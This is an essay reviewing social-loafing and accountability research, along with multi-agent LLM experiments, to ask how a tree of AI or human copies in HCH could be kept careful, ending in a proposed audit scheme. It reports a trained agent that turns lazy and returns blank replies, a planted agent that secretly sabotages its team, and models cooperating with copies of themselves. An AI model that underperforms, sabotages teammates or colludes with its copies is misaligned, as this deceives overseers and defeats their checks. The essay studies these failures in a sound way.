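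After training, the second agent, which was supposed to do the steps, often returned a blank or only summarised what its partner had written. The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model from attending to that agent's message and recording how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had influenced the predictions before training, but the second agent's influence shrank markedly afterwards.

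With the method, the pair's score on 500 maths problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems. An instruction to avoid trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%. With the researchers' own training method, it reached 78.4%.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the cause to the training formula, which divides the weight of each turn by the number of turns in the conversation. If the final answer is right, each turn counts for a half in a two-turn conversation and a quarter in a four-turn one. Training therefore favours whatever shortens conversations, as blank replies tend to do. When the researchers removed the division, the problem shrank but did not disappear. They then added credit for individual steps according to their influence.

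This remedy resembles counting each student's slips of paper separately instead of pooling them in a box. But the students reacted to what they believed about the experiment, whereas the agent's behaviour changed because training had strengthened some replies more than others, which could happen without the agent having any view about whether its work mattered.

Given this finding, if engineers approximated HCH by rewarding a tree of AI copies only for the final answer, training could produce lazy copies even if no person had ever been lazy. The scheme proposed by Christiano and colleagues avoids this particular cause of laziness because its model learns to imitate answers that a person has assembled with the help of copies.

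Researchers can estimate an agent's effort by counting tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (2026) measures workload this way in teams of identical agents that write software. Some teams whose model was too weak for the job produced a lot of text and code without finishing it. A high token count therefore doesn't prove that an agent did useful work, and an agent with a low count may just have worked efficiently.

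A team can also contain a member that works badly for other reasons. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), four GPT-5.4 mini agents prepared soup together in a video game over 720 three-minute rounds. In most rounds, one agent had secret instructions to cause trouble. Depending on the instructions, it promised one thing and did another, took over its teammates' jobs, or left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables.

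The other agents named the culprit in at least 88% of these rounds, but naming it was not enough for the team to recover. Teams recovered best when the culprit broke its promises. In 61% of those rounds, a teammate named the culprit and described the problem in a single message, compared with 31% when the culprit misplaced ingredients. Teammates also often did the work themselves, much as people compensate for a partner who contributes too little.

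Telling the agents to look harder for a culprit reduced the output of teams that had no troublemaker by 37.5%. Because the researchers planted the bad member, the experiment cannot show whether agents become careless spontaneously. Teammates could also see all of each other's actions, whereas a copy in HCH sees only its helpers' answers.

### Agents that know they are copies

Some researchers have told models that they are dealing with themselves or something similar. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

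Six of the models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change occurring by 80%. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and often resembled Hofstadter's argument that players who think alike will choose alike. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker, much as Lewis would have done. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. With only ten runs per score, small differences could be due to chance, but the models clearly disagreed.

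The models were poor judges of when similarity matters. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when they were told that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether the model expected the other player to reason the same way, not on whether the other player was the same model. In their own study, Kundu and colleagues found cooperation much harder to achieve with more than two players, which is discouraging for a tree of a million agents.

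In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four real copies of a model play 20 rounds of a public-goods game, with ten points to keep or contribute in each round. When asked to favour the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round if it was told that the others were copies of itself. When it was asked to favour its own payoff, being told this made no significant difference.

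Long and Teplica found a less encouraging pattern in two-player games where they falsely told models that the other player, a different model, was a copy of them. In the first version, most models told this gave less when asked to favour the common good and more when asked to be selfish. Long and Teplica could not explain this, and the models they tested are now old.

According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of a model that know they are playing each other do well in games where both gain by making the same choice. That knowledge hurts them when they need to choose differently, like the two driverless taxis, because both may follow the same rule of thumb.

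Like the games that people played, these measure generosity and not carefulness.

### From agents to a human copy

The findings about AI agents that apply best to copies of one person are those that depend on the agents being identical, not on motivation. Separate runs of one model tend to give the same answer before they communicate, and copies of one person would probably do the same. Identical players, whether people or programs, have trouble dividing up roles. The size of the effect may differ for copies of a person, since a person's thoughts may vary more or less from one attempt to the next than a small model's answers do.

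The experiments are much weaker evidence about whether a copy of a model would lose motivation. Checking a proof tires a person, who may not want to make the effort if it seems pointless. Nobody knows whether another line of reasoning burdens a model in a comparable way. A model might therefore stay careful where a person would not, but it might also become lazy because of a training flaw that has no human counterpart.

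Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, re-staged classic experiments with agents built to imitate human psychology, including moods, needs and wandering thoughts. In the bystander experiment, agents helped later and less often as the number of bystanders grew. But the underlying model was probably trained on many descriptions of the bystander effect, so it may have been repeating a famous result. In an experiment on cognitive dissonance, the agents matched the human results only after the researchers changed the prompts and added a system of values. Agents like these are therefore poor evidence about a situation that no person has been in.

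Researchers can run an experiment on AI copies that is impossible with people. They could tell a model either that it is working alone or that it is one of a million copies, and compare its errors and the number of tokens it uses. Neither Shehata and Li nor Bertalanič and Fortuna made that comparison. If the model made more errors when told it was one of a million, engineers planning to build a tree of such models would have a direct reason to worry. The result would be only a hint about how human copies would behave, because the model could have picked up the habit from human writing or from its training.

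## Which arrangements keep contributors careful?

The organiser of a large group can change how she judges members' work, how much depends on each of them and what she tells them about it. She can also make the work less of a burden, which Shepperd lists as a separate remedy for low effort. In HCH this last remedy is very easy to apply, though the others need more thought. All copies start from the same moment, so every copy is well rested if the person was, and 15 minutes a question is too short for any of them to become very tired.

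### A standard to meet

The easiest arrangement is to give people something to measure their work against. Even the anonymous students in Szymanski and Harkins's study were more productive when they expected to learn the previous term's average. Shepperd notes that an objective standard or a person's own earlier results can also work. The organiser of a tree could send out each question with a model answer to a similar one.

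Telling contributors what the average is can lead those above it to do less. *Social comparisons and contributions to online communities* reports a field experiment on MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations. The researchers told users how many films the median user had rated. Users below the median then rated 530% more films a month, but users above it rated 62% fewer. At those rates, someone who had been rating two films a month would rate about 13, and someone who had been rating 50 would rate 19.

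Copies would not divide into high and low performers in this way. A copy told that copies get 3% of such questions wrong would in effect learn its own error rate, and might take the figure as a warning to be more careful or as permission to make that many errors. Showing it an example of a good answer avoids this ambiguity.

Comparison with colleagues may also work only while it lasts. *Effort Gains in Occupational Teams* (Hertel, Nohe and colleagues, 2018) describes a call-centre study by Lount and Wilk in which the office displayed each employee's results for six weeks. While the results were on display, employees performed better in project teams than individually. When the display ended, their performance in teams fell below their individual performance again.

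### Someone to answer to

Organisers often try to make people careful by holding them accountable, which means leading them to expect that they will have to justify their work to somebody. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large literature on when this improves judgment, has no effect or makes matters worse. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. In the form that does, people know in advance that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know, and they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

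Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) argue in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* that people who know their audience's views can take the easy course of agreeing, while those who don't must anticipate objections, which makes them criticise their own reasoning. People who have already committed to a position tend to put their effort into defending it.

A copy in HCH answers to the copy above it, whose opinions it knows better than anyone else's. By Tetlock's account, this makes the copy above the wrong kind of audience. If it asks whether an argument is convincing, its wording may hint at the answer it hopes for, and the copy below is well placed to recognise the hint. An outsider whose opinions the copy below doesn't know would be a better judge. The researchers who monitor Bob in Saunders's second version of HCH could take that role, but the original definition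 doesn't include them.

An auditor can ask how someone reached an answer (process accountability) or only whether the answer was right (outcome accountability). *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe et al., 2011) found in three studies that process accountability led to better judgments on fairly simple tasks but not on more complex ones. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments with 1,080 people, found no overall difference between the two. Process accountability was better by 0.96 standard deviations on simple tasks, and outcome accountability was better by 0.48 on complex ones.

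Only three of the nine experiments used simple tasks, and the results varied widely even among tasks of similar complexity. The paper also lists identical group sizes for two unrelated experiments, which would bring the total to 1,362 people, so at least one of its figures is probably wrong. Because every experiment compared two kinds of accountability, the meta-analysis cannot show that either is better than no accountability. The evidence, though weak, favours asking the copies at the bottom of the tree to show their working, since their questions are meant to be simple.

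Tetlock and Mellers's *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* discusses the drawbacks of both kinds of accountability for intelligence analysts. People who answer for outcomes may manipulate the score. Division managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services, at a cost to the firm. People who answer for their process may turn it into a ritual meant to impress superiors. Copies have no bonuses to protect, so the ritual seems the greater danger for them. Tetlock and Mellers also warn that reviewers who are too alike in outlook can miss errors, and copies are as alike as reviewers can be.

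Pressure may also change which mistakes people make without making them better at the task. Tetlock and Mellers imagine equally skilled analysts judging which countries are acquiring nuclear weapons, where an analyst who dreads missing one will raise more false alarms. The same could happen to copies that check proofs. Suppose flawed proofs look worse than sound ones by two standard deviations on average. A copy that sets its threshold halfway between the two averages accepts 16% of flawed proofs and rejects 16% of sound ones. If fear of blame makes it stricter by one standard deviation, it accepts only 2% of flawed proofs but rejects half of the sound ones, and the copy supervising it has to deal with the false alarms.

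### Hidden tests and random audits

People who hire online workers often check them by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. Gureckis reports in *Mechanical Turk* that people in one of his studies had to reread complicated instructions until they answered every comprehension question correctly. About 16% of the 300 participants took more than three attempts, and one took 22. In another study, the researchers excluded nearly 40% of participants for failing obvious questions about the physical world.

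Some of those contributors may have been poor readers or computer programs. The figures do not show whether the prospect of a test makes an honest worker more careful. Gureckis worries that extra checks could exhaust the people who take them seriously and make them less careful, and he would like checks that burden only the inattentive.

Random selection comes close to keeping contributors careful throughout a task. Gureckis mentions experimenters who pick one question at random and base the participant's reward on that answer alone. Because any question might be the one that counts, the participant never reaches a point where she has earned enough and can stop trying. An organiser could likewise audit a few answers from a tree of copies without saying which, and this wouldn't delay the other copies.

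An audit of copies would reveal much more than an audit of strangers, because copies tend to respond in the same way to the same kind of question, whereas one hired worker may be careless and the next excellent. A modest sample is therefore enough to estimate the error rate for all the copies. If an auditor checks 1,000 answers from the bottom of the example tree and finds ten wrong, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. At 15 minutes per answer, the audit takes 250 hours, less than a thousandth of the time the copies spend on the whole question.

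The auditor would know that there were roughly 10,000 wrong answers at the bottom, but not where the rest of them were. Knowing which copies had written them would not help much either. An employer can replace a careless stranger with somebody better, but if one copy was careless, any other copy in its position would probably have been careless too, and the one responsible has already finished its only task. The organiser would have to change the instructions, the way copies split up questions or the person being copied. A copy therefore has little to fear from individual blame, although it may still care how the audit reflects on the person it is a copy of.

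### Being needed

An organiser can make more depend on each person instead of watching people more closely. In the 1920s Otto Köhler studied members of a rowing club who lifted weights for winter training. Witte (2002) explains in *The Köhler Effect* that the rowers lifted a weight individually and then double the weight in pairs, so a pair depended heavily on its weaker member. Compared with their members' individual results, pairs did best when one partner was moderately stronger than the other, and worse when the partners were very unequal or equally strong.

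In later laboratory experiments, weaker partners put in at least 30% more effort when their result counted for both partners than when they worked individually, according to Hertel and colleagues.

The weaker partner may want to catch up with the stronger one, or may not want to let her down. Copies are equally able, so only the second motive could affect them. Witte thinks that equally strong rowers eased off out of solidarity, to avoid outdoing each other. If so, pairs of copies might ease off too, but Witte inferred this motive from the rowers' situation and did not measure it. The wish not to let others down does seem to increase effort without rivalry. Hertel and colleagues cite experiments in which it did so even when nobody could identify a member's contribution.

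Hüffmeier and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much larger scale in relay swimmers, whose effort increased steadily from the first swimmer to the last. The first swimmer put in less effort than in individual races, and the others put in more. The later a swimmer goes, the fewer teammates are left to make up for a slow swim. Everyone except the first swimmer also gets a moving start, but that cannot explain why effort kept rising from the second swimmer to the last. A follow-up study with 228 people found that position mattered, but the swimmers' relative strength did not.

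These gains appeared only when the team had a realistic chance of a result that mattered as much as success in an individual race. Otherwise, swimmers in every position held back.

If copies behaved like relay swimmers, the top copy would try hardest, because nobody can correct its work. The million copies at the bottom would try less, like the first swimmer, because six others can still correct a bad answer. The copy above could counter this by saying which parts of the answer it won't be able to check.

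Hertel and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary jobs. They asked 137 employees in various occupations and 70 at software companies to recall three occasions when they worked individually and three when they worked in a team. For each occasion, they rated their motivation from 0 to 200.

| Motivation in the team, compared with individual work | Various occupations | Software companies |
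|---|---|---|
| Occasions when employees felt highly indispensable | +12 | +7 |
| Occasions when they felt less indispensable | −15 | −5 |
| All team occasions | −1 | +2 |

The −5 could be due to chance. In both studies, gains and losses nearly cancel in the overall averages, as they did in the large meta-analyses.

The ratings come from memory, and people tend to overlook their own losses of effort. The order of the questions also made a large difference in the first study. When employees recalled individual work first, they reported a gain of 9 points in teams, but when they recalled teamwork first, they reported a loss of 11. Having worked hard on a given day may also lead someone to remember being indispensable. The laboratory experiments are better evidence of cause because researchers decided whose result would count.

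Being needed did not noticeably increase strain in the first workplace study. The main drawback is for the organisation, which has no backup if everything depends on one person's answer and she gets it wrong.

People may also work harder for colleagues they like. Shepperd describes a study by Williams (1981) at a secretarial school, in which students whose typing speed would be pooled with that of three randomly chosen others typed more slowly than students who worked individually. Those who had picked three friends tended to type faster. No one knows whether a person would feel friendly towards a million copies she will never meet.

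### Telling people what their work is for

A contributor may be indispensable without realising it. Cosley, in *Mining Social Theory to Build Member-Maintained Communities*, used Karau and Williams's Collective Effort Model to design web pages that showed each member what they in particular could add. Ling and colleagues tested such messages on MovieLens in *Using Social Psychology to Motivate Contributions to Online Communities* (2005). Members contributed more when reminded that their contributions were unique, and also when given specific, challenging goals. But some of the model's other predictions failed. In one experiment, members with a group goal contributed more than members with individual goals.

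The MovieLens experiments counted contributions and provide little evidence about care. Chandler and Kapelner measured both the quantity and accuracy of work in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), with about 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk who labelled medical images. Some workers read that they were marking tumour cells to help researchers, some read nothing about the purpose, and some read that their labels would be thrown away. Those who knew the purpose labelled more images than the uninformed workers, with no significant change in accuracy. Those who expected their work to be thrown away labelled as many images as the uninformed workers, but less accurately.

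The workers whose labels were to be discarded are perhaps the closest human equivalent of a copy that expects other copies to outvote it. If such a copy reacted as they did, it would still return a complete answer of the usual length, but with more mistakes, and the copy above it would see no sign of them. The experiment also suggests that, for accuracy, it may matter more to avoid telling workers their work is pointless than to stress that it is meaningful.

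Explanations take time, however. A copy that spends three of its 15 minutes reading about a lemma's purpose has only 12 left to prove it. The explanation also has to be true. Copies understand how the tree works, so a copy told "everything depends on you" when four others had the same question would have reason to doubt the rest of its instructions.

### A second check

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Westbrook and colleagues observed 5,140 doses in a children's hospital for *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021). Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, but the two nurses checked independently for only 36 of those. The first nurse nearly always shared information that could influence the second. Where double-checking was required, it was not associated with significantly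 fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a dose voluntarily, perhaps because they were paying more attention or because of which doses they chose. Double-checks took over six minutes on average.

These results are evidence against checks that have become routine, but they include too few independent checks to judge those. A copy that sends its helper an answer and asks "Is this right?" is setting up a routine check. The helper would be more independent if it received only the question.

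The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader case against relying on extra safeguards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on protecting nuclear sites. Additional guards may fail for the same reason as the first ones, each guard may neglect her duty because others are there, and an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks. Sagan's argument shows that adding safeguards can do harm, but not how often.

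For voting, one can calculate how much neglect would cancel the benefit. Suppose that a careful worker who is the only one with a question gets it wrong 5% of the time. If three workers each err independently with probability e, their majority is wrong with probability

3e² − 2e³.

If each voter is as careful as the single worker, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. The vote remains more accurate than the single worker until each voter's error rate reaches about 13.5%, more than two and a half times the single worker's rate.

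Shared errors reduce this margin. Under the table's assumptions, all three workers share a certain proportion of their errors and make the rest independently.

| Proportion of errors that all three share | Individual error rate at which the vote is no better than one careful worker |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| One fifth | 11.9% |
| Half | 8.8% |
| Two thirds | 7.2% |
| All | 5.0% |

Most experiments measured the quantity of work, so it is hard to say how much loafing would raise the error rate. As a rough estimate, suppose answer quality follows a bell curve and the worst 5% of answers are wrong. If quality drops by 0.44 standard deviations, the average loafing effect Karau and Williams found in 1993, about 11% of answers are wrong. The conversion is crude because their figure is based on variation between people, not variation among one person's answers.

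At 11%, three independent workers would still do better than one careful worker, but three workers who shared half their errors would do worse. Copies might share more than half, judging by how similar one visitor's errors were in the Dutch casino competitions. One copy that knows it is alone with a question could therefore be more reliable than three that count on each other, and it would take a third of the time.

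### An arrangement for the example tree

Putting these findings together for the tree of 1.1 million copies is a matter of inference, since nobody has tried it.

- **One copy per question.** Each question at the bottom goes to one copy whose answer the copy above will use. The copy above says in a sentence what it needs the answer for, adds a model answer to a similar question and asks to see the working.

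- **A check on wording near the top.** The top copy and its ten helpers send out 110 questions between them. Before each one goes out, a fresh copy reads it without any explanation and writes down what it thinks it is supposed to do. If that is not what the asker meant, the asker rewrites the question. This takes 27.5 hours, and one badly worded question from the top copy can waste nearly 28,000.

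- **Secret duplicates.** The organiser gives 10,000 of the million bottom questions to a second copy as well, and uses the second answer only for comparison. No copy knows whether it is a first or a second copy, so the instructions can truthfully tell each one that there is a 99% chance that the copy above will rely on its answer. The duplicates add about 2,500 hours, less than 1% of the total.

- **An outside auditor.** Somebody who isn't a copy, and whose views the copies do not know, examines a random sample of answers. This includes cases where both copies agreed, because two copies can make the same mistake.

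Copies have a reason to be careful when their answers are compared, and also when they know that nobody else is doing the same job. The secret duplicates are a compromise between these conflicting aims. Because 99% of the bottom questions get no second answer, the duplicates help to measure errors but do little to correct them. If the measured error rate is too high for the copies above to cope with, the organiser will need votes on every question after all. She could then ask each voter to use a different method, which would give each one a distinct job and might reduce the number of errors they share.

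Scrutiny can also make copies timid. To show that an honest failure is acceptable, the example answers could include one in which a copy writes "I could not settle this" and explains where it got stuck.

Explaining the purpose of each question conflicts with splitting up work so finely that nobody needs the whole picture. Ought (2020) tested that kind of splitting by having people evaluate arguments one step at a time. The experiments involved no machine learning, according to Owain Evans's summary. When participants judged a claim without breaking the argument down, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Breaking it down by one or two levels improved their performance. With two levels, they were also more likely to find at least one doubtful step behind a false claim.

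However, participants' judgments varied so much that the results depended on how Ought combined them. Ought's main findings concern accuracy and do not separate low effort from low skill. Participants might have disagreed because some were better at the task, some were not paying attention, or they had different ideas of what counts as a valid step. Copies have the same skills and the same ideas about validity, so if the secret duplicates often disagreed about a step, inattention would be a more likely explanation than it was for Ought's participants. Careful copies could still disagree about a step that was too close to call.
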